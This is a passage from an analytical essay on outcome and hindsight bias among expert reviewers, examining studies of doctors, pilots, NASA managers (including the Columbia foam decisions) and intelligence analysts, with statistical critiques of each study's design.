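Plaum and colleagues conclude that years of clinical experience did not affect whether doctors showed bias, and add that Gupta's study had a similar result. But their analysis doesn't seem to test this. Their statistical model predicts the rating from the ending, the order of the cases, and the doctor's age, years of experience, sex and specialism. Like Lea's model, it compares average ratings and, as they describe it, has no term that lets the effect of the ending vary with experience. Age and years of experience also rise together, so the model can't estimate the effect of either one precisely.

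The sample would also have made a proper test difficult, because only 41 of the 191 doctors had six years of experience or less. In the abdominal pain case, comparing their outcome gap with that of the other 150 would have a margin of error of about 35 points either way, while the total gap was 44 points. Combining the cases would help, but the test could still miss a moderate benefit from experience.

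Plaum's study could also have provided evidence about investigation experts. According to a copy of its registration on the website Syfrah, the researchers planned to test physicians with experience in disciplinary law, meaning doctors who have helped to judge complaints against other doctors. But only one of the 191 participants had sat on or advised a disciplinary committee.

Banham-Hall and Stevens (2019) asked a better question about seniority, but with a smaller sample. The emergency physician Simon Carley describes and criticises their experiment in *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, a post on the St Emlyn's medical blog. The researchers asked 93 clinicians of various grades to score the care in three cases from 1 to 5 for a fictional review meeting. The patient had either fully recovered or died shortly after going home. In the swollen leg case, clinicians scored the care as poor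 when the patient died the next day and good when the patient recovered. In the headache case, they scored it as poor after a death and adequate after a recovery. The outcome made no clear difference in the chest pain case. Banham-Hall and Stevens call the effect hindsight bias, but it is outcome bias as defined here because they measured ratings of care.

They report that seniority had no impact on the tendency to show the bias, and Carley writes that the gap in scores between endings was the same for consultants, the most senior hospital doctors in Britain, as for more junior ones. The question requires this comparison of gaps, but the abstract doesn't give the numbers needed to work out how large a difference the study could have missed. If half of the clinicians were consultants and individual scores had a standard deviation of one point, the difference between the two gaps would have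 a margin of error of about 0.8 points. In the swollen leg case, where the gap was about two points, the experiment would then probably have detected the difference if consultants had shown no gap, but might have missed it if their gap had been a third smaller.

Carley adds that the study took place at one centre, and that the researchers seem to have recruited whoever was available and did not randomise the order of the cases. Every case received the full range of scores, from very poor to excellent. This fits *Mortality Case Note Review Use for Hospital Care Quality Improvement* (Te, 2021), which describes moderate to high disagreement between clinicians reviewing real patients' notes.

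### An American study in which senior doctors did better

Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*, report that outcome bias shrinks with seniority. They surveyed 181 American doctors and medical students online. Six questions described a friend who turned down a sure $10 to bet on a coin flip. The bet was good value, neutral or bad value, and each kind appeared twice, once with a win and once with a loss. Participants rated each decision on a five-point scale. For each kind of bet, the researchers subtracted the rating after a loss from the rating after a win. They then added the three differences, so a total above zero indicates outcome bias.

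Liaw and colleagues calculated a medical bias score from another three questions, which were about patients who chose to have surgery. Of the respondents who gave their rank, 66 were students, 22 were residents (training in a specialty), 12 were fellows (training further within a specialty), and 56 were attending physicians (fully qualified).

| Rank | Number of people | Average bias score, bets (−12 to 12) | Average bias score, medical cases (−8 to 8) |
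|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 66 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Resident | 22 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Fellow | 12 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Attending | 56 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The attending physicians' scores were between a quarter and a third of the students' scores. The differences between ranks were statistically significant for the bets (p = 0.036) and just short of significant for the medical cases (p = 0.058). The medical scores also did not fall steadily with rank. Fellows had the highest scores and residents the lowest, although both groups were small.

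The medical score has a more basic problem because it compares three different cases, not one case with two outcomes. The patients were a 24-year-old woman who had a pacemaker fitted successfully, a 42-year-old woman who had major complications after an operation to remove excess skin and fat from her abdomen, and a 72-year-old man whose risky hip replacement succeeded. Liaw and colleagues subtracted the rating of the abdominal operation from each of the other two ratings and added the results. Someone who thinks that a young woman with a heart problem has a better reason for surgery than a woman with excess skin would therefore get a positive score for bias, even if the outcomes had no influence. Because everyone read the same outcomes, the design cannot separate their effect from the effect of such opinions about the cases.

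Opinions about the operations seem to have affected the score. Forty-three people had a medical score below zero, compared with nine for the bets. Surgeons and anaesthetists rated the decision to have the risky hip replacement 0.42 points lower than other specialists did. Because that operation went well, the lower rating reduced their bias score, and Liaw and colleagues note that the surgeons overall showed no outcome bias on this question. But surgeons may just take surgical risk in a 72-year-old more seriously, and part of the students' higher score could come from their knowing less about operations.

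The effect of rank also depends on age, which works in the opposite direction. The researchers' model for the medical score is:

medical score = 1.59 − 0.11 × risk tolerance + 0.40 × age − 0.33 × rank

Age runs from 1 for people aged 18 to 25 to 5 for people aged 56 or over. If rank runs from 1 for students to 4 for attending physicians, which fits the reported averages, a student under 26 with average risk tolerance has a predicted score of 0.26. An attending physician aged 36 to 45 has a predicted score of 0.08, and one aged 56 or over has 0.88. The model therefore predicts that doctors are slightly less biased in mid-career than at medical school and considerably more biased near retirement. In the model for the bets, the decrease in bias with rank and the increase with age roughly cancel out between the youngest students and the oldest attending physicians. Liaw and colleagues conclude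 that outcome bias decreased with both age and rank, but in their own models it increased with age.

The age data are also doubtful. Fifty-nine people said they were 56 or older, including more medical students than seems likely, and Liaw and colleagues suspect errors or deliberately false answers. Wrong ages would distort the estimated effect of rank, because the model adjusts for age. But careless answers alone would not explain the students' higher bias scores, since people who click at random should score about zero on average.

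The best remaining evidence that seniority helps is the simple difference in scores on the bets. Students scored 1.2 points higher than attending physicians, with a margin of error of about 0.8. The difference is 0.4 points per pair of bets on the five-point scale. The bets in each pair were nearly identical, but by mistake the good bet paid $40 in the winning version and $35 in the losing one, which gave everyone a small legitimate reason to prefer the winning version. Each person also saw both versions, so someone who noticed the repetition could give the same answer again, and the score partly measures attention.

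Medical training doesn't teach doctors about coin flips, so if attending physicians really are less swayed by the result of a bet, the cause is presumably something more general than medical knowledge. Liaw and colleagues suggest that doctors may learn over a career not to judge by results, or that senior doctors may be more confident in their first opinion and so change it less when they learn the outcome. If the second explanation is right, a reviewer could have a small outcome gap and still be confidently wrong about the decision, whatever the outcome.

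The researchers also found a moderate correlation of 0.38 between people's scores on the bets and on the medical cases, which suggests that some people are more prone to outcome bias than others, whatever the subject. Part of the correlation could come from how people use the scale, because those who often pick extreme answers will tend to show larger differences on both. Gupta and colleagues found no evidence that the bias was concentrated in particular people among their 587 physicians. If they are right, it would be hard to reduce the bias by choosing the least susceptible doctors as reviewers.

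### A malpractice survey in which the ending hardly mattered

American courts rely on individual expert witnesses to say whether a doctor met the standard of care. Cooper reports in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that Cheney, one of the researchers behind the 1991 anaesthesia study, thought this was a serious weakness because experts agree so little. Arthur Hartz and colleagues at the University of Iowa tried surveying ordinary doctors instead, according to the trade article *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases*. They sent randomly chosen Iowa doctors a short account of a real primary care malpractice case, with key quotations from the medical experts on both sides, and asked whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist.

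Hartz and colleagues gave seven separate groups of doctors an account of one case each. Three were closed cases, three were altered versions of closed cases, and one was still in progress. In the three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care doctors said they would have made a different decision from the defendant's. Their answers changed substantially when the patient's symptoms were altered, but hardly changed when what happened to the patient afterwards was altered. This looks like an exception to the studies above.

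The exception may partly be due to small numbers. About 330 community doctors replied, or fewer than 50 for each account, so a comparison between two versions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An effect as large as the one in the abdominal pain case would almost certainly have shown up, but a moderate one might not have. There were also only three altered versions, and some of them changed the symptoms, so the outcome can have changed in only one or two cases.

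The doctors also knew from the quotations that each case had led to a dispute. Hugh and Tracy (2002), in *In reply*, a letter about expert reports in negligence cases, point out that experts can tell something went wrong just from being asked for an opinion. If every version of the Iowa cases implied harm, the researchers changed only the kind of harm. But Caplan and colleagues also changed only the kind of harm, by swapping temporary and permanent injuries, and found a shift of about 30 points, so the implied harm can't be the whole explanation.

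The question the doctors were asked probably affected their judgments. Caplan's reviewers judged whether another doctor's care was appropriate, while the Iowa doctors said what should have happened to the patient. A primary care doctor may have a fairly settled rule about which symptoms call for a specialist, and that rule doesn't depend on how the patient fared.

A small British study supports this explanation. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave focus groups of doctors of varying grades a case based on a published investigation of a homicide by a patient. The doctors discussed the patient's risks and how to manage them without knowing the outcome. Halfway through, the researchers told each group that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone, or had not been involved in any incident.

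In the preliminary results, the ending did not change which plan the doctors preferred, but it changed what they thought of the case. Groups told of a homicide began to emphasise passages about the danger to others that they had paid less attention to before. Groups told that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. But the doctors had already stated their own plans aloud, so they may have stuck to them to be consistent. The Iowa doctors' answers also hardly changed, though they had made no such commitment.

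So it may help to ask reviewers what they would have done before asking how good the decision was. No one has directly tested this by asking some doctors one question about a case and other doctors the other. The approach also assumes that reviewers say honestly what they would have done. Carley, the emergency physician who reviewed the Banham-Hall study, admits in the St Emlyn's post that he has too often heard about a bad outcome and thought that he would never have done that.

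The Iowa survey also gives reason to doubt that a single domain expert can reliably tell a board what normal practice is. For each case, at least 65% of the primary care doctors disagreed with the testimony of one of the expert witnesses. Most doctors, even those who had made an unusual choice about referral, assumed that other doctors would choose as they did.

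## Pilots and NASA staff judging risky decisions

Few of the medical studies compared how much knowing the outcome changed senior and junior doctors' judgments, as opposed to how severely each group judged. Aviation researchers have made that comparison with pilots, who often decide on incomplete information and hear how other people's flights ended.

Paz Goncalves Martins, Köbrich and colleagues (2023), in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, asked 60 pilots with an instrument rating, which allows them to fly through cloud by instruments alone, to rate weather-related decisions by hypothetical colleagues. Dolan (2024), in *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias*, a news report on the study, describes the four scenarios. In one, a pilot continues an approach despite a patch of heavy rain on the weather radar, and either lands safely or meets a downdraft and has to perform an escape manoeuvre.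 In another, a pilot lands in freezing rain with no report on the runway's braking conditions, and either stops safely or overshoots the end. The other two are about arriving with minimum fuel and flying above the clouds to save fuel.

The participants rated the quality of each decision, the risk the pilot took, and how likely they would have been to make the same decision. On all three measures, they judged a decision more favorably when it ended well. Martins and colleagues counted pilots with more than 2,000 hours in command of an aircraft as experts and the rest as novices, and they found this bias in both groups.

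These novices already had flying experience. A pilot with 1,900 hours in command counted as a novice, and so could an airline first officer with many more flight hours, because first officers mostly fly as second in command.

Finding the bias in both groups also does not show that it is equally strong in both. Suppose each group had 30 pilots, whose personal outcome gaps averaged about 1 point with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between the two groups' average gaps would have a margin of error of about half a point. If long experience halved the gap, a study of this size would miss the difference about half the time. To show that experience makes no practical difference, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. In this example, ruling out a difference of a quarter of a point would take at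 least 120 pilots in each group.

### Visual-flight pilots and an objection

A larger study, Walmsley's doctoral thesis *Flights into Deteriorating Weather Conditions* (2016), tested 300 pilots on flights under visual rules, which require them to stay out of cloud and steer by what they can see. Flying into bad weather under these rules is a significant cause of deaths in light aircraft. Walmsley gave the pilots five plans for a flight in a Cessna 172, a small single-engine aeroplane. Each plan came with a route map, a forecast and the current weather at both ends. The weather was within legal limits, but Walmsley had taken it from reports made at the time of real accidents.

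Walmsley assigned the endings at random. For all five flights, 91 pilots read that the aircraft had landed safely at its destination, 100 read a bad ending, and 109 read no ending. They gave ratings from 1 to 9, where higher numbers are worse.

| Rating | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending | Bad minus good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the decision to fly | 5.01 | 5.33 | 6.02 | 1.01 |
| Risk the pilot took | 5.03 | 5.40 | 5.96 | 0.93 |
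| Whether the participant could fly it safely | 4.16 | 4.76 | 5.36 | 1.20 |
| The same question, novices only | 4.76 | 4.80 | 5.60 | 0.84 |
| The same question, experts only | 3.96 | 4.74 | 5.13 | 1.17 |

The bad ending accounted for about 0.7 points of the outcome gap in decision quality, and the good ending for the other 0.3, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

Walmsley classed 176 of the pilots as experts and 104 as novices, and the other 20 did not give their flying hours. The threshold was 1,000 hours, according to Fradera's (2016) digest for the British Psychological Society, *Sorry to say, but your pilot's decisions are likely just as irrational*. Unlike Lea and Plaum, Walmsley tested whether the effect of the ending varied with expertise. He found no sign that it did for decision quality (p = 0.65), risk (p = 0.43) or the participants' view of whether they could fly the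 route safely (p = 0.36).

Even with 280 pilots, this is weak evidence that the groups are alike. The comparison of experts' and novices' outcome gaps for decision quality had a margin of error of about 0.8 points, which is most of the gap itself. A study would need nearly 900 pilots to have an 80% chance of detecting that expertise had halved the gap. Walmsley had predicted no difference between experts and novices, and a study that is too small will usually seem to confirm such a prediction.

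In the thesis's breakdown by experience, the gap was 1.17 for experts and 0.84 for novices. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.9, so it may be due to chance. The difference came mostly from the good endings. Experts who read that the flights had landed safely were more confident that they could do the same than experts who read no ending, while the good endings made little difference to novices' confidence. If that pattern is real, a lucky flight encourages experienced pilots more than novices. Fradera warns that pilots who get away with flying in unwise weather may come to see the decision as wise and take more risk next time.

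The five bad endings varied in severity. In two, the pilot flew into cloud, lost control and crashed. In another, the pilot landed in a paddock as a precaution and broke the nose gear. In the fourth, air traffic controllers guided the pilot out of cloud and back to the departure airfield. In the last, the pilot diverted to another airfield to stay in clear weather, which is arguably good judgement. The average across all five therefore probably understates how much a crash alone would change pilots' ratings.

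Walmsley and his supervisor, Andrew Gilbey, published the experiment in *Cognitive Biases in Visual Pilots' Weather-Related Decision Making* (2016), along with two other experiments on how pilots use weather information. Press coverage then overstated the results. In The Independent's *Pilots 'very likely' to misjudge flying conditions due to irrational decisions*, Gilbey said that nearly all the pilots they tested had shown these biases and that "only a small minority are an exception".

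Jose Perezgonzalez, who had co-supervised the thesis, objected twice in December 2016. Perezgonzalez (2016), *Sorry to say, but pilots' decisions were not irrational*, compared the average ratings with the wording of the scale. Pilots who read a good ending or no ending answered near the middle, which he interpreted as having no opinion about the decision. Only pilots who read a bad ending rated it differently, as "somewhat poor". In Perezgonzalez (2016), *Open letter to The Independent*, he concluded that about two thirds of the pilots showed no discernible outcome bias, and asked the newspaper for a correction or retraction.

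He is right that the data do not support a claim about nearly all pilots. Each participant read only one kind of ending, so it is impossible to tell how many of them the ending influenced. The average effect is clear, but the two groups overlap a lot. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen pilot from the bad-ending group would have judged more harshly than one from the good-ending group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if endings had no effect.

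But Perezgonzalez's own figure of two thirds has the same flaw, because an average near the middle of the scale does not show that any particular pilot was unbiased. He is also wrong that good endings had no effect on any measure. Pilots who read about safe landings were significantly more confident that they could fly the route than those who read no ending. He replies that this confidence depended on how risky the flight seemed, and not directly on the outcome. That may be so, but the outcome had changed how risky the flight seemed. Kneer and Skoczeń also found that outcomes affected some judgements by changing others. A reviewer who overestimates the risk because of the outcome will still reach an unfair verdict.

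His other point, that nobody knows the right decision in these scenarios, is harder to answer. Without a known right decision, the ratings can't show which group judged more accurately. Walmsley had picked weather that preceded real accidents, so the harsher ratings may have been the more accurate ones.

Walmsley and Gilbey do not seem to have replied to the objection directly, but their 2019 study is relevant to it. As Dolan (2019) describes in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, they asked 62 pilots how likely three planned flights were to end safely, in a turn back, or in a crash. Ten days later they told the pilots how the flights had ended and asked them to recall their predictions. The pilots remembered giving higher probabilities to both crashes and safe landings than they really had. Good outcomes can therefore distort pilots' judgement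 as well as bad ones, at least when they look back on their own forecasts. Walmsley warned against applying the results to pilots in general, since the participants mostly flew small aircraft and had limited experience.

### Lucky escapes that look like successes

In another part of that study, 142 pilots judged colleagues who took off in questionable weather and then landed without incident, crashed, or flew into cloud and managed to turn back. They rated the pilots who turned back much like those who had no trouble. Flying into cloud and managing to turn back is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not because of luck.

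Dillon and Tinsley (2008) had already found the same thing among people who work on space missions. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager similarly after a success and a near miss, but significantly differently after a failure.

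Reviewers should group the three cases differently. If the file tells them everything the manager knew, the ending adds nothing and the manager deserves the same rating in all three. If the file leaves something out, the ending is evidence, but then the near miss belongs with the failure. Take the earlier example of a deployment team that causes harm 1% of the time if it is careful and 5% of the time if it is careless. Suppose that ten near misses happen for every harm, whichever kind of team it is. Near misses then follow 10% of a careful team's releases and 50% of a careless team's, and a reviewer who starts at even odds should conclude after one near miss that the team is careless with this probability:

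P(careless, given a near miss) = (0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.83

This is the same 83% as after actual harm, because only luck separated the two. Nothing in the file justifies treating a near miss as a success while treating a failure differently.

Dillon and Tinsley report the same pattern among students and among NASA employees and contractors, so people with experience at NASA also made this mistake. As with the pilots, this does not show that the pattern is equally strong in both groups. Working for NASA or one of its contractors is also a loose measure of expertise in managing missions.

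Dillon and Tinsley also tested how near misses affect people's own decisions. Students entered a vehicle's daily operations on a computer, could call up information such as estimates of wheel damage, and earned payoffs. In one experiment, everyone read the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

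Dillon and Tinsley found that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A near miss can be a good reason to think a hazard is less dangerous than feared, but they concluded that this explanation did not fit the finding well. They speculate that the feeling of risk comes from association and the estimate from applying rules.

In 2011, Dillon, Tinsley and a colleague studied near misses involving hurricanes and floods. People who had read about near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. This was true of the general population and even of people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, on whether to evacuate before a hurricane, near misses still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

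Outcome bias therefore treats unlucky people unfairly and also protects people who decided badly but were lucky, much as a good outcome made poor care look better in the Dutch chest pain case. Nobody asks for a review of such a decision, and the next person takes it as a precedent. Paz Goncalves Martins and colleagues raise the same concern about pilots, who may hastily copy other crews' decisions that happened to end well.

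### The foam strikes before the loss of Columbia

During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the shuttle's wing. The foam was there to stop ice from forming on the tank, which held very cold fuel. Columbia broke up on its return two weeks later, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how foam loss, which the original designers had forbidden, came to seem routine over twenty years.

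The shuttle's specifications ruled out any shedding of debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. Its heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that lightly pressing a thumbnail into one left a mark. Yet on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA replaced more than 300 tiles. Engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle to fly if they had known about the debris shower beforehand. Debris damaged the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, on every flight after that.

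Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam where a strut joined the tank to the orbiter. The board had good enough pictures of 72 flights to tell whether foam had come off there, and found that it had on seven, including Columbia's last. NASA had not noticed two of the seven until the board asked it to recheck its pictures.

After each landing, managers had to explain why it was safe to fly again. In 1983 they closed the first case of foam loss once technicians had repaired the tiles, and the paperwork did not mention fixing the cause. In 1992, a piece of foam about 26 by 10 inches came off and left the largest area of tile damage in the programme's history. One office called this an accepted risk and another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993, managers were closing cases of foam loss from other parts of the tank as "in-family", meaning within the range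 of what they had seen. The board concluded that with each successful landing, engineers and managers increasingly saw foam loss as inevitable and either unlikely to endanger the crew or an acceptable risk.

They also had a more frightening near miss to learn from. In December 1988, debris from the nose cap of a booster rocket hit the shuttle Atlantis, leaving 707 marks and knocking off one tile. The shuttle's commander, Robert Gibson, said it looked as if someone had blasted it with a shotgun. The missing tile happened to lie over a thick aluminium plate, and Gibson told the board that without the plate the heat of re-entry might have burned through. Mission controllers had asked that crew to inspect the damage with a camera on a robotic arm. In 2003, managers declined both to have Columbia's crew look for damage and to request pictures from orbit.

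The last chance to act came in October 2002, when a piece of bipod foam about 4 by 5 by 12 inches hit one of the boosters and left a hole 3 inches deep. A working group that analysed the launch pictures recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers refused, although they had classified every earlier bipod loss they knew of that way. They asked for an analysis instead, then let its deadline slip until after Columbia's planned return.

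At the review before the next flight, Jerry Smelser, the manager of the external tank project, argued for launching, partly because foam had not caused dangerous damage to the orbiter in 112 flights. This was weak evidence that foam was safe. If foam had a 1% chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a one in three chance of 112 flights without a disaster (0.99^112 ≈ 0.32). Most of those flights also provided little evidence about large pieces. NASA then knew of four flights on which foam had come off the bipod ramp, and the shuttle had survived all four. If each loss had carried a one in three chance of destroying the shuttle, it would still survive all four about 20% of the time.

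Smelser also pointed out that everyone who applied the foam had more than 20 years' experience. The board replied that this did nothing to reduce the chance of losing foam again. NASA's safety office also estimated a 99% probability that foam would stay on the ramp, but it started counting after the last loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says it tried not to view the foam decisions only in hindsight, but it knew the outcome, so its own judgement needs the same scrutiny. It calls the 1988 and 2002 debris strikes "strong signals" in retrospect, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that such signals look stronger to people who know the outcome. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that something unexpected happened on many parts of the shuttle on every mission, so foam loss did not stand out to the people deciding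 whether to launch.

Some of its criticisms would hold even if Columbia had landed safely. The launch case wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. The 99% estimate was based on a bad count. Managers launched twice without the analysis they had requested, and they had no engineering reason to think that large pieces of foam were harmless. A reviewer could have found all of these faults on the day Columbia launched. The complaint that managers ignored a strong signal depends much more on how the flight ended.

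Besides being influenced by good landings, managers were under pressure to complete part of the International Space Station on time, and the board thinks this pressure affected their choice not to class the 2002 foam loss as an anomaly. One case can't show whether outsiders would have judged the foam better. But the people who came to accept the foam loss knew the shuttle extremely well, including its decades of safe landings.

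### Getting organisations to notice near misses

*Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) later tested whether messages from an organisation could make people take near misses more seriously. The messages stressed accountability, the importance of the project, or caution about risk. They made MBA students and NASA managers and contractors more critical of near misses.

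A message about accountability might make people harsher about every decision without making them less biased. A fairer group would rate near misses and failures more alike and give the same reasons for both.

Records from real missions suggest something similar. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes an analysis of anomalies over two decades of unmanned NASA flights, led by Brigham Young University business professor Peter Madsen and published in the *Journal of Management* as *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, and more likely when leaders put safety above other goals and stressed the project's significance. These periods were not randomly assigned, so something else may have changed at the same time. For instance, an accident would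 make leaders talk more about safety and engineers report more.

Airlines are better than most organisations at collecting near misses, but they still overlook some. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied this problem in a later paper, which the Georgetown McDonough School of Business summarises. They warn that success leads to complacency, because decision makers settle into routines and stop looking for improvements. Some events, such as false alarms or poor handling of an aircraft as it slows down after landing, seem too harmless to deserve attention. The researchers advise airlines to report a wider range of near misses and to look for events that the industry once thought unacceptable and now regards as normal. An AI company choosing which of its near misses to report would presumably face the same difficulty.

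How people describe a near miss also affects how much risk they take afterwards, according to research on natural hazards. People who see it as a disaster that did not happen take more risk, because it suggests to them that the system can cope, while people who see it as a disaster that almost happened become more willing to protect themselves. The 1988 strike on Atlantis fits either description, since the shuttle came home but an aluminium plate may have been all that saved it. Reviewers have to consider both descriptions if they write down what prevented the harm and whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

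## Intelligence analysts and inquiries into intelligence failures

Intelligence agencies estimate what foreign governments and armed groups will do, and when an estimate is badly wrong, a committee or commission often investigates. Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, argued in 1978 that these investigators tend to judge analysts too harshly, and that analysts tend to judge themselves too leniently. The CIA (1999) reprinted his article as a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that shaped how American analysts learn to guard against bias.

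Heuer described how hindsight bias affects three groups of people who look back on an intelligence estimate. Analysts who wrote it remember being more confident beforehand in the actual outcome than they were, so they overrate their own work. Officials who read it forget how little they knew beforehand, so they underrate what it taught them. Overseers who investigate a failure think the event was easier to foresee than it was, and blame the analysts for missing it. Heuer thought this bias explained much of the criticism that analysts attributed to their critics' ignorance or self-interest.

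### Heuer's evidence came mostly from students

Heuer's evidence about analysts came from an experiment by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Before President Nixon visited Peking and Moscow in 1972, they asked 119 people to estimate the probability of fifteen possible events on each trip, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. If their memories had erred at random, the figure would have been about half. The bias was weaker when people were asked after only two weeks, and weaker for events they believed had not happened. Hedden's argument that an outcome is evidence about the earlier odds does not excuse these mistakes, because the right answer was the number each person had written down.

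To examine how readers judge intelligence reports, Heuer used a set of experiments in which about 320 people answered factual questions from almanacs and said how confident they were. One group then received 25 new questions with the correct answers marked and was asked to respond as if they hadn't seen the answers. They overestimated what they would have known on 19 of the 25 questions in one run and 20 in another. To examine how overseers judge intelligence work, he used Fischhoff's experiment about the conflict between the British and the Gurkhas.

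Heuer admits that the people in these experiments were students, but he thinks the results also apply to intelligence officers. He argues that the experiments concern basic mental processes, that the results match his own experience, and that experts, including intelligence analysts, had shown the same pattern as students in similar tests. He cites no study for the last claim.

He also ran a small test, which required analysts who had given numerical probabilities for events whose outcomes later became clear. CIA estimates rarely met either requirement, but he found several such analysts, who had worked on two very different subjects, and asked them to recall their estimates. He gives no figures and describes the conditions as far from ideal and the results as "not clear-cut", though he thought they tended to support the experiments on students.

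Heuer nevertheless expected the biases to be stronger in professionals than in students, because professionals' careers and self-esteem depend on having been right. That is plausible, but analysts put their estimates in writing, so they can check what they said.

The nearest direct evidence on professionals comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts' forecasts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's blog summary of Tetlock's book, reports that many of these experts claimed to have given higher probabilities to events that happened than they really had. Experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, were less prone to this error than those who fit events into one big theory, whom he called hedgehogs. So experts may differ in hindsight bias, and a board can't assume that two people with the same credentials will be equally prone to it.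 But this result is about how experts remember their own forecasts, so it is weak evidence of how fairly they judge other people's.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures outcome bias or hindsight bias in working intelligence analysts. David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, has tested analysts on other kinds of judgement, and the results don't fit the usual picture of overconfident professionals very well. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) cites studies in which analysts were less confident than their accuracy justified. These findings don't contradict Heuer, who was writing about what analysts remember after the event, but they make it risky to assume that analysts generally overrate their work.

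Mandel and Tetlock also criticise how agencies train analysts to avoid bias. Heuer and others devised techniques that spread through the American agencies and then to other countries with very little testing. The best known is Heuer's "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which analysts list the evidence in rows and the possible explanations in columns, then judge how consistent each item is with each explanation. When colleagues suggested in 2010 that someone should test it, Heuer replied that common sense was enough. Mandel and colleagues tested it on a task that involved estimating probabilities. Analysts trained and instructed to use the technique were more likely than untrained analysts from the same cohort to change their estimate of a probability when its components were listed separately.

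They also worry that a warning against one bias can just push people towards the opposite one. Analysts who hear only about overconfidence may become vaguer about everything, including what they know well. Review board members who hear only that reviewers are too harsh may become more lenient without becoming less biased.

### Experienced agents and the wording of a choice

One experiment compared intelligence personnel with novices, but it tested how they make risky choices, not how they review past decisions. In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), the psychologist Valerie Reyna and her colleagues gave 30 risky choices to intelligence agents, college students and older adults with degrees. Jarrett (2013) gives an example in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*. A disease is expected to kill 600 people. In one version, participants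 choose between saving 200 people for sure and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In the other, they choose between 400 people dying for sure and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die, with a one-third chance that no one does.

The two versions describe the same options, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. People tend to take the sure option when the wording is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about lives lost, which psychologists call a framing effect. The agents' choices changed more with the wording than the students' did, and the agents were more confident. The older adults were generally about as biased as the students, and sometimes more, but less biased than the agents.

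Reyna explains this with a theory that people remember both the exact details of a problem and its gist, and rely more on the gist as they gain experience. The gist of the first version is that the sure option saves some people while the gamble may save none. The gist of the second is that the sure option kills some people while the gamble may kill none. An experienced person who relies on the gist will therefore choose differently in the two versions. The researchers also changed the problems in a way their theory predicted would strengthen the effect, and the students then looked as biased as the agents.

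This experiment suggests that years of professional experience don't reliably protect people from irrelevant features of a problem. It measured sensitivity to wording rather than outcome bias, since participants weren't asked to judge a past decision and never learned how a gamble turned out. Someone easily swayed by wording could still rate a colleague's decision the same whether it ended well or badly. If Reyna is right about gist, "the patient died" or "the war came" might weigh heavily in an experienced reviewer's impression of a case, but that is speculation.

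The sample also limits what the results can show about expertise. It included only 36 intelligence personnel, compared with 63 students and 54 older adults. About three quarters of the personnel were special agents and 16% did administrative work, so most were not analysts. They had worked for their agency for seven years on average, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Spooky Judgments*. The researchers chose the older adults to resemble the students, so the agents may have differed from both groups in ways unrelated to experience, such as the traits that lead people to apply to an intelligence agency.

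A larger follow-up, *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased* (Reyna, Roue and colleagues, 2025), tested 259 certified public accountants and 648 students and found less of a difference between experts and students. The wording influenced both groups, and the accountants did not do relatively better on a business problem than on the disease problem, although business is their field. Other researchers argue that people may reasonably read the two wordings as implying different things. Reyna and colleagues reply that people who understand the two versions as equivalent still show the effect.

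### Who to blame for a surprise attack

Jack Davis, who spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst, manager and teacher, tried to work out a fairer way to assign blame. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints his essay on the subject. Davis accepted Heuer's point that critics exaggerate how well they would have done, and proposed a scorecard based on the methods available at the time. He blames analysts if they neglected a method in regular use that would have produced a sound judgement, managers if such a method existed but their other priorities kept it out of regular use, and leaders if they ignored it for political reasons. He blames history if no available method would have produced a sound judgement.

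The scorecard has the advantage of letting reviewers conclude that nobody was at fault. But it requires them to assess whether a method would have worked, and hindsight distorts that assessment. A reviewer who knows that war broke out can easily imagine a method that would have predicted it, and may be tempted to call a judgement sound only if it was also correct.

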